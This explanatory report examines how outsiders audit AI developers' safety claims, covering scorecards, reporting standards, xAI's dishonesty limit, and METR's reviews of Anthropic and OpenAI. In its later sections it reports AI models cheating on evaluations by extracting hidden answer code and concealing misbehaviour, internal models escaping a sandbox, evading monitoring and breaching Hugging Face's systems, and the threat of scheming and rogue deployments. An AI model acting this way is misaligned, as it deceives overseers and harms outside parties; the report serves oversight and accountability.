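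Microsoft got full marks on the scorecard for encouraging outside reports of flaws. But a year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bug bounties run by Microsoft, Google and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, said the commitment was so vague that such a bounty arguably complied. Microsoft may have changed its rules before the scorecard's cut-off date, but a yes-or-no indicator would not have revealed the exclusion either way.

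The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may behave better, or they may simply publish better documents. An auditor can't determine which from a scorecard based on disclosure, but can use it to decide what to ask each company.

### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

Even when a developer publishes a test result, readers may not have enough detail to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to address this problem, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and has a six-part checklist.

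| Part | What the developer should report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat concerned, a sample question, and any results that would establish or rule out the dangerous ability | Whether the test bears on the safety claim |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, and how people or programs graded the answers | Whether a small question set or poor grading could explain the score |
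| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools used | Whether the model could have done better |
| Model performance | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether a difference between models is more than chance |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none | What "better than experts" means |
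| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, the time allowed for review before release, and any disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

These details matter even for well-known benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published test of laboratory procedures with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. A reader unaware of the change might compare scores from the two versions as if they were the same test.

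Some of this information could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave it out of the public report and give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then contributes a statement to the report.

STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the test or the conclusion. A developer could get a high mark by fully describing a weak test, although readers could then see that it was weak. They still could not tell whether the developer had run another test and left out the result.

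### The review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, a group of independent reviewers examined a more difficult judgement, Anthropic's conclusion that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers had only public evidence to check it against.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) defines two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

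Most of the evidence on CB-2 came from experts who used a helpful-only version of the model to develop catastrophic scenarios. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

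Testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, presented guesses as firm estimates and made over-optimistic plans. It also sometimes misrepresented published findings. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses would prevent the model from replacing a specialist.

Some other results were less reassuring. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell whether a plan came from a team with a plant-disease specialist or one with a general microbiologist. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests the model can make up for much of a generalist's missing expertise, at least on a defensive task.

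The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they objected that the conclusion relied too heavily on a few people's opinions. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and only three had assessed chemical weapons. The objection is statistically sound. Even if those three were a random sample of qualified chemists, the fact that none gave a top rating would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 63 per cent of such chemists would give one. With ten experts, the limit would still be 26 per cent.

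The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in a test that involved predicting how well RNA sequences would perform and designing better ones. The 57 people who took the test could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (short pieces of text). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Cost is a crude measure of effort, but a larger budget might well have improved the model's score.

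The reviewers did not mention that Anthropic had tried a larger budget. It gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports on an earlier model's attempts, and the scores improved on every measure. This supports the reviewers' suspicion that the standard test understated the model's ability, although the improvement may have come from the reports rather than the extra time and tokens. The result does little to undermine Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below CB-2. The model already matched top human performers on the standard test, and Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's poor ideas and judgement in the work with experts.

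The elicitation problem in that work may be more serious. Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. The finding was based on those weaknesses, so the experts may have underestimated the model in the areas that led to the finding. Anthropic replies that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the released model, but concedes that the problem modestly reduces its confidence.

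The reviewers were most concerned that no outside body had checked the overall conclusion. Outsiders had contributed to individual tests, such as the RNA task, which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded. METR had also tested the model for risks from automated AI research. But Anthropic did not report that anyone independent had examined all the evidence on chemical and biological risk. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an assessor who could see the unpublished data, ask questions and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

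The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is weak confirmation, because they were reading the company's own account. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the published results, but not whether Anthropic had left out an expert's objections. Readers can also interpret the same evidence differently. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Another outside analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, nevertheless assumes that the new model is more capable. This matters because Anthropic had already said that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

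Developers may also have an incentive to find that a model is below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The company also gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than weaker models, which reduces the harm if its CB-2 judgement is wrong.

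### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Some commitments are much easier to check. In February 2025, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, published a draft safety framework with placeholders for limits, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", which no model could have broken. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, replaced the draft and set an actual limit. A model can be deployed only if its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark is less than 1 in 2.

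MASK is a public benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A tester asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that encourages it to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer any question that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited. The company argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant.

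This justification does not fit the framework, which has no exception for coding models. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the card, where xAI says it ran the tests because the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model. The card does not mention the limit. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may matter more in a coding agent, because the agent acts with less supervision. A company could reasonably set a different limit for coding tools, but it should do so before it sees the score. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published four months later, kept the limit in the same words and still made no exception.

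So xAI's own documents show that it released a model that failed its deployment criterion, but not that the model was dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from an AI system with harmful goals. If so, the limit was easy to check but would have provided little protection even if xAI had respected it.

Later models exposed gaps in the framework's wording. For example, it does not specify which mode counts when a model can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can skip this reasoning to answer faster. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with reasoning and 63 per cent without it, so the model passed only with reasoning.

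The MASK result in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) may not be comparable with earlier ones because it comes from a modified version of the test. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) records that the company corrected the MASK results for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, five days after the date of the original card. Auditors should therefore save dated copies of the documents they rely on.

### How wording makes a commitment checkable

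The framework with the MASK limit has another, equally precise limit. To be deployed, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI developed these questions with SecureBio and keeps them private. There are good reasons for this, but it means that outsiders can compare xAI's reported score with the limit but cannot check the score itself.

| Commitment or threshold | Stated limit | Who can measure it | What public documents can settle |
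|---|---|---|---|
| White House: protect unreleased weights | None | The company | Whether the company describes adequate protections |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A description, with no score | Experts with a helpful-only model | Whether the published evidence supports the conclusion |
| xAI: restricted questions | Less than 1 in 20 | xAI and anyone it gives the questions to | Whether the reported score is within the limit |
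| xAI: MASK | Less than 1 in 2 | Anyone who can query the model | Whether the reported score is within the limit, which outsiders can also test |

A commitment also needs a clear trigger. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that Google had run additional ones. The promise did not define a material increase, so outsiders could not prove that the trigger had been met, though such a large jump makes it hard to deny.

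OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity ability. Critics said its framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

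A more checkable version of xAI's promise might read: "Before releasing any model, we will run the original MASK test in every mode available to customers and publish the results. We will not release the model if its dishonesty rate is 50 per cent or higher in any mode." Releasing Grok Code Fast 1 would clearly have broken this promise, and so would releasing Grok 4 Fast. To exempt coding models, xAI would have to say so in advance and define a coding model.

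A company can meet a precise promise without making its models safer, by choosing a test that is easy to pass or training the models to do well on it. A judgement like CB-2 probably can't be reduced to a single benchmark score, but a developer can make it easier to check by fixing the procedure in advance, including how many experts will take part, who will choose them, which ratings would mean the model had crossed the threshold, and which outside body will see all the ratings.

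Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about each promise six months after making it. Auditors should also judge the strength of a promise separately from whether the company kept it. Otherwise, a company that promises very little could get a better score than one that narrowly misses a demanding target.

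## Outside review of developers' unpublished evidence

Readers of public documents see only what the developer chose to publish. A developer can also show unpublished evidence to an outside organisation under a confidentiality agreement and let that organisation report whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. The public still can't see the evidence, but it no longer has to rely entirely on the developer's account of it.

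Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or of sections of them. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR (2026) also read the full text of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Only a reviewer who has read the removed passages can judge whether they change the report's conclusion.

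### The steps of a review

A review starts from the developer's argument in its Risk Report. The reviewer then receives a confidential supplement, sends written questions and drafts a list of disagreements. The developer can respond with more evidence or correct its report. It checks the review for confidential information before publication.

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered the risk that a model could automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the date of each step.

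| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Anthropic gives a small METR team a confidential supplement, which the two sides can discuss in a shared Slack channel |
| March 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of disagreements |
| April 14 | METR sends a draft of the review |
| April 27 | METR sends two versions, one on the report as it stood and one on the report with the corrections METR expected |
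| May 8 | METR publishes both versions |

The supplement contained an internal review of the report, the questions from a staff survey, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also reused evidence from its March review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

The process took nine weeks. Anthropic's conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model the company had already developed.

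### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and so could not fully automate AI research. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work could no longer support the first step because its models scored too close to the maximum, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent.

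That option is far too broad for a claim of very low risk. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would produce the same result as sixteen who put it at 1 per cent. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If the question had confused three people in each direction, this would have corrected the three answers that overstated the risk but not the three that understated it. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

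The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the survey's opening lines that it would help rule "in or out" ASL-4, a category in Anthropic's policy that requires stricter protections. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these problems minor. It was more concerned about the answer options, and about whether employees can judge AI's effect on their work at all.

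Staff opinion can also err in the other direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

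### Accepting the conclusion without the report's evidence

METR rated the main claims in Anthropic's argument separately. Its ratings of three of them show where the argument was weakest.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields, judging by AI research | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
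| The risk of a catastrophe from this model, or a less capable one, automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but doubted that one followed from the other. A model could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enough to create the dangers Anthropic had described. METR also thought AI research was probably an early indicator for fields such as biology, but wanted an argument for that assumption.

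METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's private correspondence also helped, including details of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still considered outside evidence necessary.

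That outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. A reviewer deciding before the release would have had neither METR's test results nor several months of experience with customers. A model that a company uses only internally may never acquire such a public record. The same reasoning would be much weaker for weapons, because someone who gets useful help with a weapon has a strong reason not to report it.

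### The miscounted answer

Anthropic wrote in its report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question. The company said this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer.

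In its original review, METR rated this a significant issue. It also objected that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the question, which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it dropped them from the updated version of its review. It advises readers to use the original, which records the errors.

The error involved one answer out of 16 and changed little, but it favoured Anthropic, affected the company's main evidence, and was invisible in the published documents. The clearest benefit of a document review is that someone can compare the summary with the material it summarises. METR discovered the error only because Anthropic described that person's response accurately in private. If Anthropic had repeated the mistake in its correspondence, METR would probably have missed it, since METR never saw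 the original conversations.

### Reviewing a weapons claim from the records

Document review is especially useful for claims about weapons because the developer has already run the dangerous tests. A reviewer can examine the methods and results without asking the model for new weapons instructions. Anthropic's February report has separate chapters on known and novel chemical and biological weapons. METR did not review these chapters and says it lacks expertise in the subject.

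SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, has this expertise. In a pilot, it reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports using unpublished data and the company's answers to follow-up questions. Such a reviewer can often settle a point that readers of the public version cannot. For example, someone with the grading sheet from Anthropic's planning trial could have quickly told Ho and Berg whether scores could exceed 100 per cent.

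A reviewer with the test records could also regrade a random sample of answers. If she checked 100 and found no mistakes, she could be 95 per cent confident that graders had wrongly marked at most about 3 per cent of all the answers. She could compare the tested version of the model with the one on sale, and read the comments of experts who disagreed with the majority. The February report also covers jailbreaks that work on almost any question and how Anthropic dealt with them. She could match each reported attack to the date the company blocked it.

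Outside review cannot correct a weak test. The records may show that the testers used poor prompts, but not what better prompts would have produced. The reviewer also sees only the files she receives, so she should ask for a list of every relevant test the company started, including those it abandoned, and choose which to examine herself.

An outside reviewer also needs earlier versions of a developer's thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who checked only the new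 threshold could correctly confirm that the models did not meet it, and miss that they might have crossed the old one.

SecureBio has published the rules it follows for assessing models. It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public reports if its access was insufficient. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result. Developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details, and states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers can't judge the importance of redacted passages themselves.

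The rules describe how SecureBio intends to work, but they don't show what a particular contract allowed. Anyone can still use them to check whether a SecureBio report discloses its access, funding and redactions as promised.

### Four companies in one assessment

A reviewer of a risk report can assess only the argument the developer chose to make. In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, its first *Frontier Risk Report*, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how the companies used those models.

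METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies it assessed could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It looked separately at what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. To assess the agents' abilities, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess whether they would attempt harm, it examined public reports, cheating in its own tests, and incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

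METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Tests of a single model could not have supported this conclusion, because it also depends on how well a company watches its agents and how the company would respond. METR also argues that regular assessments of a whole company suit these risks better than a single assessment when a model goes on sale, since staff may use the model internally before then.

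The strength of the evidence varied. METR could measure how well models performed without writing out their reasoning, and the models did badly enough on hard tasks that METR concluded monitoring their written reasoning was likely to work. Monitoring would be less reliable if a developer had trained a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, and on this point METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not done so intentionally.

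### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The following month, METR published an evaluation of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access through an online interface to the final model and a version without its usual restrictions, and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the four-company assessment.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

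| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that the model was not significantly better at software and research than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the main conclusion of an independent evaluation rested partly on results supplied by the developer.

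METR also took some comfort from the misbehaviour it saw. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed it, so METR reasoned that the company could probably detect worse tendencies too. This inference is reasonable for faults as obvious as these, but it offers little assurance about a model that hides its faults better. METR acknowledged that fewer incidents in future might worry it more, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour more carefully.

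### What a company attestation is worth

The questionnaire answers and the statements about training are company attestations, formal statements of fact given to an evaluator who may not be able to check them. OpenAI supplied an early set for GPT-5 in 2025, in response to what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading.

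An attestation is informative to the extent that a company would be less willing to make it if it were false. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a company has not trained its model to disguise its reasoning, and that a company that has not done so would always say so. A denial raises her confidence to 95 per cent if 20 per cent of companies that had done it would deny it, but only to 85 per cent if 70 per cent would. She has to estimate these rates herself, because nobody has measured how often AI companies' attestations are false.

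Developers can make false statements about their safeguards in good faith. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The new rating was still no higher than "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters. Before the company discovered the gap, a senior employee could have signed a statement that the classifiers were working and sincerely believed it.

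Legal penalties deter lies but do less to prevent honest mistakes. An evaluator should therefore ask how the company knows a statement is true. "Our classifiers screen all traffic" is much weaker than "on June 3 we sent test prompts through each of our 14 access routes, and the classifier blocked them on all 14." The second statement gives the evaluator something to request, such as the test log, and would expose a route the company had forgotten to include.

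An outside reviewer can also check a random sample of a company's statements against the underlying records. Suppose the company signs 20 statements and the reviewer checks five. If four of the 20 are false, the reviewer has a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 25 per cent. The company has to sign before it learns which five will be checked, because otherwise it could take care over those alone. For some statements, particularly claims that nobody did something, there is no convenient record, so the reviewer may instead interview the staff who would have done it.

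A refusal to sign can also be informative, although a company may have innocent reasons for it. For example, its lawyers might reject a broad statement that its engineers believe. The evaluator could then offer a narrower statement and publish both the wording the company accepted and the wording it declined.

### Vetoes and redactions

Reviewers who see confidential material usually give the developer some control over what they publish. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR submitted its review of the automated-research section for approval. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could indicate where. Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It made no redactions and did not use the veto. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

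If a company could secretly veto reviews, even the favourable ones it allowed would be weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a favourable conclusion about a safe model and a 30 per cent chance for an unsafe one. A favourable review is then 2.7 times as likely for the safe model. But if the company commissions three independent reviews and suppresses the unfavourable ones, a safe model has a 99 per cent chance of at least one favourable review and an unsafe model has a 66 per cent chance. Publication of a favourable review is then only 1.5 times as likely for the safe model.

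METR's agreement with Anthropic included a good protection against a hidden veto. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared. The protection works less well against subtler pressure, since a reviewer who knows the developer can veto her review may soften a criticism without being asked.

The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were different. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though both sides informally understood that the company would check only for confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on unpublished information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation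 as robust formal oversight.

In November 2026, Anthropic's right to redact proved more restrictive than its unused veto had been. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

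| Assessment in 2026 | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-research section, May | Redact, or veto publication | Neither |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions based on unpublished information | Changed no conclusions, according to METR |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress, November | Redact unpublished information | Removed most of the key evidence |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If the second reason is right, the public has an interest in the secrecy. But that reason is also convenient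 for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and outsiders can't tell which redacted passages would have helped a competitor.

The missing evidence matters because people disagree about what the findings mean for Anthropic's commitments. The Next Web reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote after reading METR's November report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. To judge this for themselves, readers would need to know what was causing the acceleration, and much of that information is redacted.

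Developers have reason to worry about the security of material that reviewers hold. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A group that keeps several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so a developer might reasonably let reviewers read the most sensitive files but not keep copies.

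METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than auditors whose clients pay them. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But companies give it access and let it use their models for free, including for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked a review could decline to take part in the next one.

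### Four levels of assurance

Because these reviews differ so much in access and scope, readers need a way to compare them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit justifies. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
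| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly covers a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of company-wide risk | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
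| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The paper predates METR's 2026 reviews, but its descriptions of the levels suggest how to classify them. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1, since it covered one model and depended on OpenAI's questionnaire answers and benchmark scores. The review of Anthropic's automated-research section also fits AAL-1, because METR worked from the company's summaries of its own evidence. A specialist review of a weapons chapter would be at the same level if the reviewer received only selected data and written answers. She could use her expertise to notice a bad argument, but not to determine whether a file was missing.

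The four-company assessment comes closer to AAL-2, because METR tested internal models and considered how the companies would respond to a rogue deployment. METR still relied on statements about training that it could not fully check. The November study had the deepest access to internal data and staff, but it covered a narrow set of questions about the speed of progress, whereas AAL-2 requires a broader view of risk across the company. None of these assessments could rule out a determined effort to deceive the reviewer.

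An assurance level describes how confident the auditor can be, but readers of her report may have much less evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. That would have allowed more people to check the November findings without publishing information competitors could use. But the company's directors have an interest in a good result, so a regulator would be the more useful reader.

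The same paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion is valid, and automatically withdraw the conclusion if those conditions no longer hold. For a weapons review, the conditions might include the model version, the access routes that the filters cover, and the wording of the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, and could require such conditions in any audit it ordered. When The Next Web reported on the August document, the Trust had not yet requested an audit.

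## Assessment from inside the developer

A reviewer who has only a developer's files can check the company's reasoning, but she can't tell whether a safeguard described in the files was running last month. To find out, she has to examine the system and question the people who operate it. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

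In 2026, three AI companies' internal models broke into other organisations' systems. That September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host assessments inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, is the most detailed proposal for running them. The research organisation GovAI led the work.

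### Claims that need inside evidence

Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. These models often have fewer restrictions than the versions customers get, and some never go on sale. Because they run inside the company, nobody can check a promise about their behavior by querying a released product.

Even a developer's own pre-release tests may miss failures that appear in internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited use by staff in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

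Claims about training are just as hard to check from outside. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can grow during training and then become hidden if the model learns to word its reasoning innocently. An assessor therefore needs checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 as an example. During one phase of its training, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be under test rose from 2 to over 20 per cent.

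An inside view also helps show whether safeguards run as described. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic. Yet the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. A figure can be accurate for one category of activity and still mislead about the whole, and an outsider who reads only the figure cannot ask which activities it leaves out. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements.

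Protection of model weights belongs on the same list, because testing it may mean attacking the company's live systems with its permission. Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their minimum scope but describe it as a high-priority extension that developers can pursue at the same time.

An embedded evaluator still can't run a test that asks someone to build a weapon. She could, however, question a helpful-only model on the company's own machines, which carries less risk of a leak than giving her access to it over the internet.

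### The Hugging Face breach and its investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of internal models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. The models escaped, evaded internal monitoring and compromised the systems that run Hugging Face's service. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the models had behaved.

The two groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after the company agreed to more visits so that they could clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts of their report. They asked how OpenAI had assembled the data they were analysing and obtained a more complete set of transcripts. An outside reviewer can make the same requests by email, but the exchange is slower, and a company may hesitate to send sensitive files.

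The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, far more than a few people could read in the time available. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They also estimated that the records were missing about 10 per cent of the activity of the agents under investigation, and found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed might not accurately show what those agents had done.

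The investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which limited what they could say about causes. They concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, but they had to infer this from what the agents had written and done. With access to the model, they could have run a similar scenario in isolation, without a scoring program, to see whether the agents still tried to break out.

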